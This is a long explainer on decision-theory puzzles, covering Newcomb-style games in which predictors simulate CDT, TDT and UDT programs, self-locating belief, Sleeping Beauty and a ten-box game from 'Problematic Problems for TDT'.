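If an Agent that hears "yes" is the drawn program, its code is random, so the problem description it contains could be false. The Agent could also be running inside a larger program that reverses its answer. Tapatakt dealt with these possibilities by making the draw strongly favour simple programs, having the programmer write the Agent as briefly as possible, and giving the Agent a goal that its actions can affect only if the description is true.

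### Two programs and two boxes

In the first version, each program received two long code numbers, one for itself and one for the drawn program. A commenter pointed out that a program might run out of time before it had finished comparing them. Tapatakt suggested just telling the program whether they matched, which turns the game into this:

```
def matching_game(player, distribution, a, b):
    sim    = draw(distribution)
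    box_B  = b if sim("yes") == "one-box" else 0
    choice = player("yes" if sim == player else "no")
    if choice == "one-box":
        return box_B
    return a + box_B
```

Tapatakt compared two programs that a programmer might submit. Call them P and M. P takes one box if it hears "yes" and both boxes if it hears "no". M always takes both. Here is what each gets as the player:

| Program drawn | P gets | M gets |
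|---|---|---|
| P | $1,000,000 (hears "yes") | $1,001,000 (hears "no") |
| M | $1,000 (hears "no") | $1,000 (hears "yes") |
| Any other that one-boxes on "yes" | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Any other that two-boxes on "yes" | $1,000 | $1,000 |

M gets $1,000 (*a*) more than P if the predictor draws P, and the same amount otherwise. If *d* is the probability of drawing P, M's average lead is *da*. A programmer who wants the most money should therefore send M. A CDT agent that is sure it is the player behaves like M, while a TDT agent that hears "yes" behaves like P.

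The size of the two-boxer's lead depends on the list of programs the predictor draws from. If the list includes every program up to an enormous length, *d* is close to zero, and one reader regretted spending an hour on a puzzle about an unfathomably small amount of money. Another commenter imagined a list of only two programs, which give opposite answers when they hear "yes". The one-boxer then averages $500,500 and the two-boxer $501,000, so the lead is $500.

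The exact-copy problem from the game with 10,000 variants doesn't arise here, because the player gives up Box A only when it hears "yes" rather than in every game. According to TDT, even a player with no links to the other variants should one-box on "yes".

### Sending a program and choosing as one

P is on the list whether or not the programmer sends it, so sending M loses nothing and earns an extra $1,000 whenever P is drawn. A program that has received "yes" can't use this argument, because the drawn program, whose choice determined what went into Box B, has the same code and received the same answer, so if one one-boxes, the other does too.

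One commenter said that a program deciding what to do can "change logic itself" so that its code gives a different answer, but that a programmer can't. This fairly describes how a TDT agent reasons, though a causal theorist would see it as an argument against reasoning that way.

Another commenter, who replied to both posts, thought the conflict came from using two different probability distributions. Before the draw, the predictor is no better than a random number generator, so the programmer wants a program that takes both boxes. After a "yes", the predictor has in effect made a perfect prediction, so one-boxing is better for the program. On this view, the only remaining question is whether an agent should still care about possibilities its evidence has ruled out.

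The commenter saw no hidden fact that could settle this. They preferred to go by the updated probabilities. They said the programmer could have submitted a program that always defects, and the Agent needn't make up for that mistake. But they called this a subjective view that other decision theorists might never share. Someone else replied that the UDT answer was right and that they didn't see what was weird about it.

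The commenter was then asked whether they would also refuse to pay in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In that problem, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid after tails. An agent that pays averages $4,950, and one that refuses averages nothing. UDT recommends paying, even though the player already knows that the coin landed tails when the predictor asks for the $100.

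The commenter was answering a version that replaces the coin with a mathematical statement. They wouldn't pay if the statement was as simple as 1 + 1 = 2, but probably would if it was complicated enough. In that case they would still identify with the person they had been a moment earlier, who didn't yet know whether it was true.

In both problems, an agent's earlier preferences conflict with its later ones, but the case for UDT seems weaker in Tapatakt's. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the predictor rewards a player after heads for what it would have done after tails. M gets no such reward for taking both boxes when it hears "yes". It always gets exactly $1,000 in that case, while P gets $1,000,000. M makes its extra money when it hears "no", and P would make the same choice on hearing "no". M is ahead only because it is a different program from P, which the predictor sometimes draws.

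Newcomb's problem raises the same dispute over reference classes. M never earns less if we compare players who faced the same drawn program, but the one-boxers earn $999,000 more if we compare players who heard "yes". The first comparison is the right one for a programmer, who can't affect the draw. Someone who thinks one-boxers have the better argument in Newcomb's problem should use the second for a program that has heard "yes".

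TDT is still open to the criticism Yudkowsky made of CDT. A TDT agent that learned about this game before the draw would want to rewrite itself as M, provided that the drawn program couldn't do the same. Adding a comment to its code instead wouldn't work, because the commented version is also on the list and would one-box whenever the predictor drew it.

### Would UDT really take both boxes?

In Tapatakt's version of UDT, the agent considers which program it would have been best to send. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that also judges policies by the beliefs it had before observing anything, but evaluates their consequences as an EDT agent would. If this agent supposes that it one-boxes on "yes", it may also have to suppose that other programs that reason the same way do so.

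Wei Dai's original statement of the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), suggests the same conclusion. The agent doesn't explicitly update its probabilities when it receives an input. It may ignore a possible world only if nothing in that world runs the agent on this input and events there don't logically depend on the agent's output. A game in which the predictor draws the agent's own code doesn't meet these conditions.

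Neither of Tapatakt's posts works out what follows, but the calculation is short. Let *L* be the probability of drawing a program linked to the player's answer to "yes", including an exact match. Let *R* be the probability of drawing a program that computes this answer and gives the opposite one. If the player's policy is to one-box on "yes" instead of two-boxing, its expected winnings change by

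(*L* − *R*)*b* − *da*,

where *d* is now the probability of an exact match. The player gives up Box A only if there is an exact match, but a linked program fills Box B in every game in which the predictor draws one.

In the first version, every program on the list is equally likely. The commenter who wrote about the two distributions argued that each program has an "evil twin", which differs only in making the opposite choice on "yes" and is just as likely to be drawn. If the exact match and its twin are the only relevant programs, *L* and *R* both equal *d*, and the result is −*da*. One-boxing loses exactly as much as the programmer loses by sending P instead of M. The commenter added that the player can't avoid this by treating its twin differently, because the more complicated program that does so also has an evil twin.

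In the later version, the draw strongly favours simple programs. A program that runs the Agent and reverses its answer has to be longer than the Agent, so *R* should be well below *L*. If the only linked program is an exact match, one-boxing is better as long as *R* is less than 99.9 percent of *d*. An agent that reasons this way would therefore decide before hearing anything to one-box on "yes", and learning of the match wouldn't change its mind.

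So the difference between beliefs before and after the match can't explain the whole disagreement. The disagreement also depends on whether the player treats the drawn program's choice as fixed while it considers its own options. A programmer treats it as fixed, and so does an agent that follows Kosoy's precursor rule, but a standard UDT agent doesn't.

Tapatakt's later post includes a fourth approach that fits this calculation. The Agent is logically linked to every program that uses the same decision procedure, and the list contains many of them. Even before the draw, the programmer can expect a higher payoff if all of these programs cooperate, so the Agent should cooperate. The three approaches that recommend cooperating still agree that the programmer would have done better to send a program that never cooperates.

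### Does a lucky match count as a prediction?

Tapatakt thought either answer had an odd consequence. If the Agent should cooperate, a simple program that does no reasoning can earn more on average than a perfect reasoner, even though nobody set out to predict that particular reasoner. A prediction can also matter to an agent when it is correct by accident.

If the Agent shouldn't cooperate, then a logical link between its choice and something it cares about isn't always a reason to act. Tapatakt suggested that a prediction might matter only if it has a common cause with the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the player's code causes both. In the lucky draw, the two programs match by chance, so the prediction and the choice have no common cause.

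This rule wouldn't help TDT in Problem 1. The simulated agent and the TDT player both run TDT because somebody devised the theory, so they have a common cause. The player would therefore still one-box and get $1,000 less than a CDT player.

The rule also does badly in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that programmers on two planets with no past contact happen to write exactly the same program, and that the two copies meet and read each other's code. Each can be certain that the other will make the same choice. With the payoffs used for Alice and Bob, they would get $3 each by cooperating. But under this rule they would both defect and get $1 each, because their match has no common cause.

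## The player may be the simulated agent

Every CDT agent so far, except the one in Tapatakt's puzzle, has been sure that it is the player. If the simulated agent runs the same program and hears the same announcement, the CDT agent has no good reason to be sure. It may be the simulated agent, whose choice does affect Box B.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without supposing that a choice can change the past. Because a player could base the choice on anything, such as whether the words in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters, Aaronson concluded that a predictor who is never wrong must be running a complete copy of the player. The player then can't tell whether they are the original or the copy. The statistician Radford Neal had the same idea independently and discussed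 it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Neal had written a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

One of Aaronson's readers took the argument to mean that the simulated agent should leave Box A behind so that the real agent could take both boxes. Aaronson replied that the real agent would also take only one box, but would find $1,000,000 in it. An agent that doesn't know whether it is the simulated or the real one can't plan a different choice for each role.

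Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulated agent and not the player. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about where in the world one is. If the agent is simulated, one-boxing causes the player to find *b* in Box B. If it is the player, one-boxing costs it *a*. A CDT agent that wants the player to end up with as much money as possible therefore one-boxes when

***sb* > (1 − *s*)*a*.**

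With the usual sums, one-boxing is better for any *s* above about 0.1 percent. In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, the natural value of *s* is one half, and one-boxing is better by $499,500.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) compares this figure with EDT's, which is about $999,000 for a nearly perfect predictor. The CDT figure, $499,500, is half as large because each of the two agents counts only what its own choice causes. The two agents' figures add up to $999,000, the difference between leaving with $1,000,000 and leaving with $1,000.

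The argument works only if the predictor actually runs a simulation. One commenter warned Aaronson that if his solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a player had heard of it and accepted it. Taking both boxes would then be the better choice. Neal agrees that CDT agents should two-box against a predictor who relies on people's traits, and one-box only against a predictor who simulates their thoughts. In drnickbone's games, the predictor always runs a simulation, but not always of the player's program.

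### Counting copies in the coin game

In the coin game, the predictor simulates a CDT agent or a TDT agent with equal probability. Suppose everyone knows that the player runs CDT. In 1,000 games, 1,000 CDT players and about 500 simulated CDT agents hear the announcement. About a third of these CDT agents are simulated, so one answer is that *s* is 1/3.

Another answer is that *s* is 1/4. The coin is fair, and a CDT agent would hear the announcement however it landed, so hearing it seems to be no evidence about the toss. The agent should then give each result a probability of one half. If the predictor simulated a CDT agent, there are two CDT agents, so the agent should divide that half equally between being the simulated one and being the real one.

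| The CDT agent is | Counting copies ("thirding") | Starting from the coin ("halfing") |
|---|---|---|
| The player, after a TDT simulation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The player, after a CDT simulation | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The simulated agent | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Gain from one-boxing | $332,667 | $249,250 |

The CDT agent one-boxes under both rules, as does the simulated CDT agent. TDT agents already one-boxed, so every program the predictor might draw now takes one box, and Box B is always full. The CDT player gets $1,000,000 instead of an average of $501,000. If the simulated CDT agent is willing to help whoever the player is, a TDT player also gets $1,000,000, up from an average of $500,000. CDT then no longer earns $1,000 more than TDT.

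The thirder's figure fits these winnings exactly. There are 1.5 CDT agents per game on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, which is how much the CDT player's average has risen. Multiplying the halfer's figure by 1.5 gives only $373,875.

If the CDT agent doesn't know which theory the player runs, it has even more reason to think it is simulated. Suppose half the players run each theory. Then 1,000 games include about 500 CDT players and 500 simulated CDT agents, so *s* is 1/2 for a thirder and one-boxing gains $499,500. Half of the simulated agents would be filling the box for a TDT player, so if the agent cared only about CDT players, the gain would fall to $249,500, and one-boxing would still be clearly better.

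### CDT gets a Problem 1 of its own

None of this helps in Problem 1, where the predictor always simulates a TDT agent. A CDT agent that hears this announcement knows it doesn't run TDT, so it must be the player. Its *s* is zero, so it still takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than a TDT player.

However, a CDT agent that reasons about its location can now lose in the same way. When the predictor always simulated a CDT agent, Box B used to be empty and everyone got $1,000. Now the simulated CDT agent one-boxes in case it is simulated. A CDT player does the same, but a TDT player knows that it isn't the simulated agent and takes both boxes. These are the winnings if CDT agents don't know which theory the player runs and want the player to do well:

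| Simulated agent | CDT player gets | TDT player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always TDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Fair coin | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Which type of agent earns more can also change in the game with 10,000 TDT variants, where the predictor simulates a CDT agent 10 percent of the time. If each variant is linked only to its exact copies, all of them take both boxes. CDT agents one-box, because a thirder CDT agent gives itself a one-in-eleven chance of being simulated when the player is a CDT agent. Box B is then full a tenth of the time, so CDT players average $100,000 and TDT players $101,000.

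So CDT agents did better in the earlier games partly because they were certain who they were. Without that certainty, agents of either theory can finish $1,000 behind agents of the other, depending on whose program the predictor runs.

### Does the simulated agent want the player to be rich?

The simulated agent never receives the million, so the argument works only if the agent cares about what the player gets. Aaronson said in the comments on his post that he was assuming this. Neal (2006) supposed that the simulated agent had sympathy for the real one, or that the player had always intended to give the money to charity.

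An agent that values only money it receives itself gets nothing if it is simulated, whatever it chooses. It should therefore choose as if it were the player, which for a CDT agent means taking both boxes. Neal accepts this. If all the CDT agents in the coin game have this goal, the CDT player again averages $501,000 and the TDT player $500,000. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT player with this goal gets $1,000.

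But even a little concern for the player can be enough to justify one-boxing. If a simulated agent values each dollar the player gets at *w* dollars of its own, the condition for one-boxing becomes *swb* > (1 − *s*)*a*. A thirder in the coin game one-boxes if *w* is above 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. If Box A held $250,000, *w* would have to be above 0.5.

Neal doubts that complete indifference makes sense. People change from minute to minute, he argues, so someone who cared only about the person they are now would have no reason to care about their own future either. But the two cases seem different, because the person who wakes up tomorrow will have grown out of the person who goes to bed tonight, while the simulated agent never turns into the player. Someone could consistently care about the first relation and not the second, and a programmer could write an agent that counts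 only payments to itself. Still, refusing to give up a fifth of a cent to get a near-duplicate a dollar would be a strange sort of selfishness.

A predictor who wants to defeat the argument could simulate a CDT program with a different goal. If the predictor announces that the simulated agent cares only about its own money, a CDT player that cares about others can tell that it isn't the simulated agent. The simulated agent and the player then both take two boxes, and the player leaves with $1,000.

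Some people think that a simulation would have no experiences, and might conclude from having experiences that they are the player. This reasoning doesn't help a program, because the simulated program would reason the same way, wrongly conclude that it was the player, and leave Box B empty.

### Sleeping Beauty

The names "thirding" and "halfing" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Whenever she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Elga said she should then think the probability of heads is one third, and Lewis replied in 2001 that it is one half. In the coin game, the draw that produces two CDT agents corresponds to tails in Sleeping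 Beauty.

Neal (2006) uses a bet to argue for one third. Every time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. A thirder accepts because she expects to gain 33 cents each time, while a halfer refuses because she expects to lose 50 cents. Accepting is the better policy, because it brings in $4 after tails and costs $3 after heads, an average profit of 50 cents per experiment.

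But that halfer was reasoning causally, taking each bet by itself. A halfer who follows EDT expects to make the same choice on both days. Accepting then means an even chance of winning $4 or losing $3, so she accepts too. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, reports the philosopher Rachael Briggs's related point that Beauty is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, only if she is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist. The paper answers that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem, though a committed causal theorist could give up halfing instead.

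The box game has the same pattern. If the linked share is *L*, a thirder's probability of being simulated is *L*/(1 + *L*). Putting this into the condition for CDT gives *L* > *a*/*b*, which is TDT's threshold. A halfer's probability is *L*/2, which gives a threshold about twice as high. The TDT calculations in earlier sections took *L* straight from the sampling distribution, as a halfer would. A thirder who follows EDT or TDT gives extra weight to the games with two linked agents, then also counts both agents' choices, and so one-boxes too readily. With the usual sums, the thresholds are:

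| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.1% | About 0.2% |
| EDT or TDT | About 0.05% | 0.1% |

For a program that behaves the same way when simulated, the programmer would set the threshold for one-boxing at a linked share of 0.1 percent. If the linked share is 0.15 percent and no unlinked agent one-boxes, a CDT halfer takes both boxes and gets $1,000, although one-boxing would average $1,500. If the share is 0.07 percent instead, an EDT thirder one-boxes for an average of $700 and gives up a certain $1,000. CDT works with the thirder rule and EDT with the halfer rule, but each makes mistakes with the other rule. So we can't use the winnings to decide which rule is right unless we have already chosen a decision theory.

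Some arguments don't use bets. Neal (2006) gives Beauty a companion, the Prince, whom the experimenters wake on both days however the coin lands. If the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should think heads has a probability of one third, because if the coin lands heads, she is awake on only one of the two days. Neal asks why Beauty should disagree with someone who knows everything she knows. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses a similar character, Prince Probability, and argues that "I am awake now" is real information for Beauty, contrary to what Lewis thought.

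Suppose a second coin decides whether a technician in the coin game watches the simulation or the real choice, and the technician doesn't know which it is. The technician sees a CDT agent. This rules out only one of the four equally likely cases, the one in which the technician is watching a simulated TDT agent. The other three then have a probability of one third each, so the technician agrees with the thirder. A halfer can reply that the technician learned something by seeing a CDT agent, because they might have seen a TDT agent, while the CDT agent couldn't have found itself running TDT.

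Neal's method supports thirding less here than it does for Beauty. In his method, Beauty asks how likely it is that somebody has exactly her present experiences. Her two days would differ in small ways (a fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday), so waking twice gives those experiences two chances to occur. But two runs of a deterministic program on the same text are identical, and somebody with the CDT agent's experiences is certain to exist whichever program the predictor simulates. By this method, then, the agent learns nothing about the coin.

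Halfing also has an awkward consequence. If the CDT agent then learns that it is the player, the halfer's probability that the predictor simulated a TDT agent rises from one half to two thirds, even though the coin was fair and the agent has learned only that it is in the role that exists however the coin lands. Some halfers avoid this by keeping the probability at one half both before and after the news, which is called double halving. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) combines a general version of that rule with EDT.

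### Which policies can CDT endorse?

Cooper and colleagues asked whether this approach works beyond simple simulations, that is, whether a CDT agent with suitable self-locating beliefs could always endorse the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

In their setting, a policy gives a probability for each act. Parts of the world called dependants also make choices, and a dependence function maps the agent's policy to each dependant's policy. A dependant that is an exact copy of the agent has the same policy, while a less exact copy might follow it only most of the time.

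A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else can't increase its expected utility, as CDT calculates it, by acting differently just this once. This test doesn't compare the policy with every alternative.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if every dependant is an exact copy, the best advance policy is always ratifiable for a CDT agent that uses thirding. This result applies to the coin game. When *L* is above the threshold, a program's average winnings rise steadily with its probability of one-boxing, so the only ratifiable policy is to one-box every time.

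Cooper and colleagues extended the result to dependants that aren't exact copies. Their first method replaces each dependant with a set of simulations and a rule for combining the results. This works if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. Their most general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, needs no simulations. The agent gives more weight to being a dependant that responds strongly to small changes in its policy.

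They proved that if the dependence functions are differentiable, so that small changes in the agent's policy have smooth effects, a policy is ratifiable under this method exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its expected payoff. The policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable, since no nearby policy is better. "Best in advance" is meant evidentially here, so if a predictor went by the player's genes, one-boxing could count as the best policy even though adopting it would have no effect on the predictor.

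This is a real gain for a causal theorist, but it may have a consequence that seems even stranger than one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues suggest that anything certain to act as the agent does might deserve the same treatment as a copy. The agent may then have to give some probability to being a predictor's forecast, even when the predictor has simulated nobody.

### Bad policies can pass too

A policy can also pass the test by being the worst one available. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, whom a drug forces to make her choice twice without remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

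1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore thinks she has six chances in seven of being simulated. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy and the second is the worst. CDT endorses both because a small change in *p* makes no difference at either point.

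The same thing can happen with boxes if the predictor simulates the player three times and goes by the majority, a case Neal considers. A simulated agent's choice then matters only if the other two disagree. If the others are certain to one-box, no single simulated choice can change the prediction, so an agent might as well take Box A too. The best policy is to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. This earns an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing.

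Neal shows that this policy is stable, but his formula has another stable solution, always taking both boxes. If the other agents all two-box, one simulated agent can't produce a majority for one-boxing, so it has no reason to one-box. The player then gets $1,000. A CDT agent that initially expects its copies to two-box can keep two-boxing indefinitely, while a TDT agent that treats all four choices as one would compare the two policies and avoid two-boxing.

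Finding the best policy can also be hard. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), even telling whether some strategy reaches a given payoff or every strategy falls clearly short of it is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The paper instead looks for strategies from which the agent wouldn't gain by deviating just once, because they suit optimisation algorithms better. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) applies the idea to several players and shows that the strategies in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching to another strategy, also pass the corresponding tests under both CDT and EDT.

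### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't cover cases where the contents of Box B depend discontinuously on the player's probability of one-boxing. For example, Nozick's predictor leaves Box B empty for anyone who randomizes their choice. A player who is certain to one-box finds the million in it, but a player who one-boxes with probability 99.9 percent finds it empty.

Cooper and colleagues proved that no way of adjusting the agent's beliefs can handle every case of this kind. They set two modest conditions on those beliefs. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and must think that its choice there makes the copy more likely to choose the same way. Second, it must give no probability to being in a situation that can't occur. They then constructed a problem with a jump in which CDT can't endorse the single best policy under any beliefs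 that meet these conditions.

The agents must also be able to randomise independently. The paper illustrates this with an agent who may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulated agent didn't buy. If the simulated agent bought neither, the predictor chose a box at random.

If the two agents toss separate coins to choose a box, the player finds the $3 half the time and makes an average profit of 50 cents. If their coins always land the same way, the player always buys the empty box and loses $1, so the best policy is to buy neither. A CDT agent can't endorse that policy because, whatever it believes about the simulated agent, at least one box seems to have an even chance of containing $3, which gives it an expected value of $1.50 for a price of $1.

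## Ten boxes, with the prize where simulated agents are least likely to look

In Problem 2 of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the predictor again puts the money in the box that a simulated agent is least likely to choose. This time it always simulates TDT agents, whoever the player is.

There are ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. One contains $1,000,000 and the rest are empty. The player must take exactly one box. The predictor announces that it has already run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem, and that it put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied for least likely, it chose the one with the lowest number.

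```
def ten_boxes(player):
    p      = choice_probabilities(TDT, announcement)
    lowest = min(p.values())
    prize  = min(box for box in p if p[box] == lowest)
    return 1000000 if player(announcement) == prize else 0
```

### Why a TDT player wins one time in ten

Suppose the TDT agent takes the ten boxes with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₁₀. The player and the simulated agent run the same calculation, so they arrive at the same probabilities, although each then makes its own random draw. The prize is in the box with the smallest probability, so the TDT player's chance of winning is

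min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*₁₀).

The prize is in the box the TDT player is least likely to choose, so the player's chance of finding it is the smallest of the ten probabilities. These add up to 1, so the smallest can't be above 0.1, and it equals 0.1 only if the player chooses all the boxes equally often. The boxes then tie, and the tie rule puts the money in Box 1. The TDT player finds it one time in ten, for an average of $100,000.

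A CDT player can work all this out, so it takes Box 1 and gets $1,000,000 every time, as does an EDT player. With *n* boxes, a TDT player's chance of getting the prize is 1/*n*, while a CDT player still gets it every time. In Problem 1, a CDT player could win at most about twice as much as a TDT player, but with a thousand boxes here, it wins a thousand times as much on average.

The TDT player knows where the money is too. But if TDT agents acted on this and took Box 1, the simulated ones would have taken it as well, the money would be in Box 2, and the player would get nothing. A TDT agent that couldn't randomise would always get nothing, whichever box it chose. One commenter called the game a kind of anti-Prisoner's Dilemma, which rewards an agent only for choosing differently from its opponent, so any agent playing against itself does badly.

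Another commenter tried to defend TDT by counting the simulated agents' winnings. If the predictor ran ten simulations, the ten simulated TDT agents and the real one each had a 10 percent chance of $1,000,000. Their expected total was $1,100,000, more than CDT's $1,000,000. But the simulated agents never receive any money. This way of counting would also make TDT look better the more simulations the predictor ran, although no real player would be any richer.

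### Randomising against the wrong target

Randomising is normally a good defence against a predictor. A commenter illustrated this with a game in which the predictor simulates the player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player didn't choose. Someone who always picks the same box gets nothing, and someone who tosses a coin gets $50 on average. Nobody can do better, because the predictor simulates every player.

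The same is true with ten boxes if the predictor simulates the player and otherwise follows the rules of Problem 2:

| Player's strategy | Predictor simulates the player | Predictor simulates TDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take each box equally often | Wins 10% | Wins 10% |
| Always take Box 1 | Never wins | Always wins |

The commenter compared the two-box game to choosing a combination for a safe. A burglar who knows that the owner picked the combination at random still doesn't know the combination. In Problem 2, however, the predictor uses the probabilities rather than any particular draw, and anyone who understands TDT can calculate the probabilities.

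When a predictor does target the player, CDT can be the theory that does worse. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses a version of the game from Cooper and colleagues in which each box costs $1, the prize is $3, and the player can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid being offered the boxes. A CDT agent that expects to buy a box and lose its dollar has a reason to pay the 20 cents, although it could keep all its money by refusing both boxes, as a TDT agent can.

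drnickbone thought that defeating randomisation, so that another kind of agent could win, took a new twist, and asked whether anyone had studied one. Nobody in the discussion supplied a reference.

### Does the result need an exact tie?

Suppose TDT agents take Box 7 slightly less often than the others, with probability 0.1 − ε. The predictor then puts the money in Box 7. The TDT player's chance of winning falls by only ε, but a CDT player who still takes Box 1 gets nothing. If ε is one in a million, the change costs the TDT player an average of $1 and the CDT player $1,000,000.

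A commenter on *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* pointed out this sensitivity. To find the money, a CDT player has to know TDT's probabilities as precisely as the predictor does.

drnickbone suggested that TDT agents could exploit this. They would choose which box to avoid by a calculation that only they and the predictor had the computing power to finish. A CDT agent that tried to simulate them would see what looked like equal probabilities and take Box 1, and it would have only about a 10 percent chance of being right.

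This is a much cheaper way to deny CDT its lead than two-boxing in Problem 1, which would cost a TDT player $999,000. But a TDT agent that cares only about its own winnings has no reason to do it, because choosing evenly is worth one dollar more. A CDT agent with enough computing power could also finish the calculation and win every time.

The predictor needs precision too. If it has the agent's source code, it may be able to prove that the probabilities are equal by checking where the program uses random bits. But as drnickbone noted, a program could keep drawing bits depending on what it had already drawn, and then there might be no easy proof.

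A commenter proposed that the predictor should be required to estimate the probabilities by counting choices in a finite number of runs. If the TDT agents choose evenly, chance mostly determines which box is chosen least often. With a million runs, ties for least chosen are rare, and Box 1 has the money only about 10.02 percent of the time. CDT's average lead shrinks from $900,000 to roughly $240.

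If the predictor runs the simulation only once, a TDT player's best policy is to toss a coin between Boxes 1 and 2. The money goes in Box 2 if the simulated agent takes Box 1, since that is the lowest-numbered box it didn't take, and in Box 1 if it takes Box 2. The TDT player wins half the time, and other players can no longer do better.

drnickbone's answer was that the predictor could treat the boxes as tied if it found no statistically significant difference after, say, a billion runs. This puts the money back in Box 1. TDT agents could favour Box 1 by an amount too small to detect, but after a billion runs that would be worth only about $10 or $20 to them. A TDT agent that wanted to spoil the game for CDT would have to deviate by more than the predictor's margin of error, which is still cheap.

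The tie rule also matters. One commenter asked why the predictor didn't pick randomly among the tied boxes, which would give every player a 10 percent chance of finding the money. drnickbone replied that choosing the lowest number was arbitrary, but that the rule had to be deterministic so that the money's location could be calculated.

CDT's advantage here therefore seems more fragile than in Problem 1, where a small change in the simulated agent's probability of one-boxing only slightly changes how often Box B is full.

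### Favourite and unlucky numbers

So far, all the TDT agents have used the same probabilities. In *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone considered what they could do if their source code differed.

Each program could use its own code to calculate a favourite number, either 1 or 2, and always take that box. Suppose that half the programs favour Box 1 and half favour Box 2, and that the predictor simulates one of them without revealing which. The money is then in whichever of these two boxes the simulated program doesn't take. A TDT player has a 50 percent chance of finding it, five times its chance when choosing evenly among all ten boxes, and a CDT player can do no better.

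The predictor can prevent this by showing the simulated program's code to both the player and the simulated program. A TDT player whose code matches has to go back to choosing evenly among the boxes, and wins 10 percent of the time. Any other player can take Box 1.

A commenter read the rules differently. On this reading, the predictor shows each simulated program the code of some other, randomly drawn program. drnickbone found a strategy for this version in which each program calculates an unlucky number from 1 to 10:

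1. If the code it sees has a different unlucky number, the program nearly always takes the box with that number, and never takes the box with its own.
2. If the code it sees has the same unlucky number, the program chooses almost evenly but takes that box slightly less often than the others.

A simulated program is least likely to take the box with its own unlucky number, whatever code it sees, so the predictor puts the money there. The player sees the simulated program's code and can calculate that number. The player's own unlucky number is different nine times in ten, and the player then wins almost every time. When the two numbers match, it wins about a tenth of the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore about 91 percent.

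If the predictor instead averages over many runs in which the program is given different codes, each program needs to pick its own number only slightly less often, on average, than any other. It can then try for the money almost every time, even when the numbers match, and its chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

| How the predictor simulates TDT | TDT player wins | CDT player wins |
|---|---|---|
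| One program, with its code kept secret | 50% | 50% |
| One program, which sees its own code and matches the player's | 10% | 100% |
| One program, which sees one other program's code | About 91% | 100% |
| One program, averaged over many other programs' codes | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Many different programs, with their choices pooled | 10% | 100% |

In the last row, the predictor puts the money in the box that TDT programs as a group are least likely to take. Favourite numbers could now leave every program without the prize. If half the programs took Box 1 and half took Box 2, for example, the money would be in Box 3. drnickbone thought TDT agents could only "give a collective groan" and spread their choices evenly. They could do this by assigning each box to a tenth of the programs, but then the programs assigned to Box 1 would always win and the others never would. If each program instead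 picks each box with equal probability, they all have the same 10 percent chance.

### Agents from the future

Every version so far mentions TDT in its rules, so drnickbone offered one that doesn't. In it, the predictor makes its best projections of the future, samples agents from them in proportion to their numbers, and puts the money in the box those agents are least likely to take.

If nearly everyone in the future runs TDT, drnickbone argued, the game is much the same as before, and a CDT player in the present can still take Box 1 and win. But this holds only if the sample contains no CDT agents, or too few to stop the predictor from treating the boxes as tied.

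Suppose CDT agents make up 10 percent of the sample and the TDT agents continue to choose evenly. Each box then gets 9 percent of the choices from TDT agents, and the CDT agents add their 10 percent wherever they go:

| CDT agents' choice | Box 1 | Box 2 | Each other box | The money is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take Box 1 | 19% | 9% | 9% | Box 2 |
| All take Box 2 | 9% | 19% | 9% | Box 1 |
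| Spread evenly | 10% | 10% | 10% | Box 1 |

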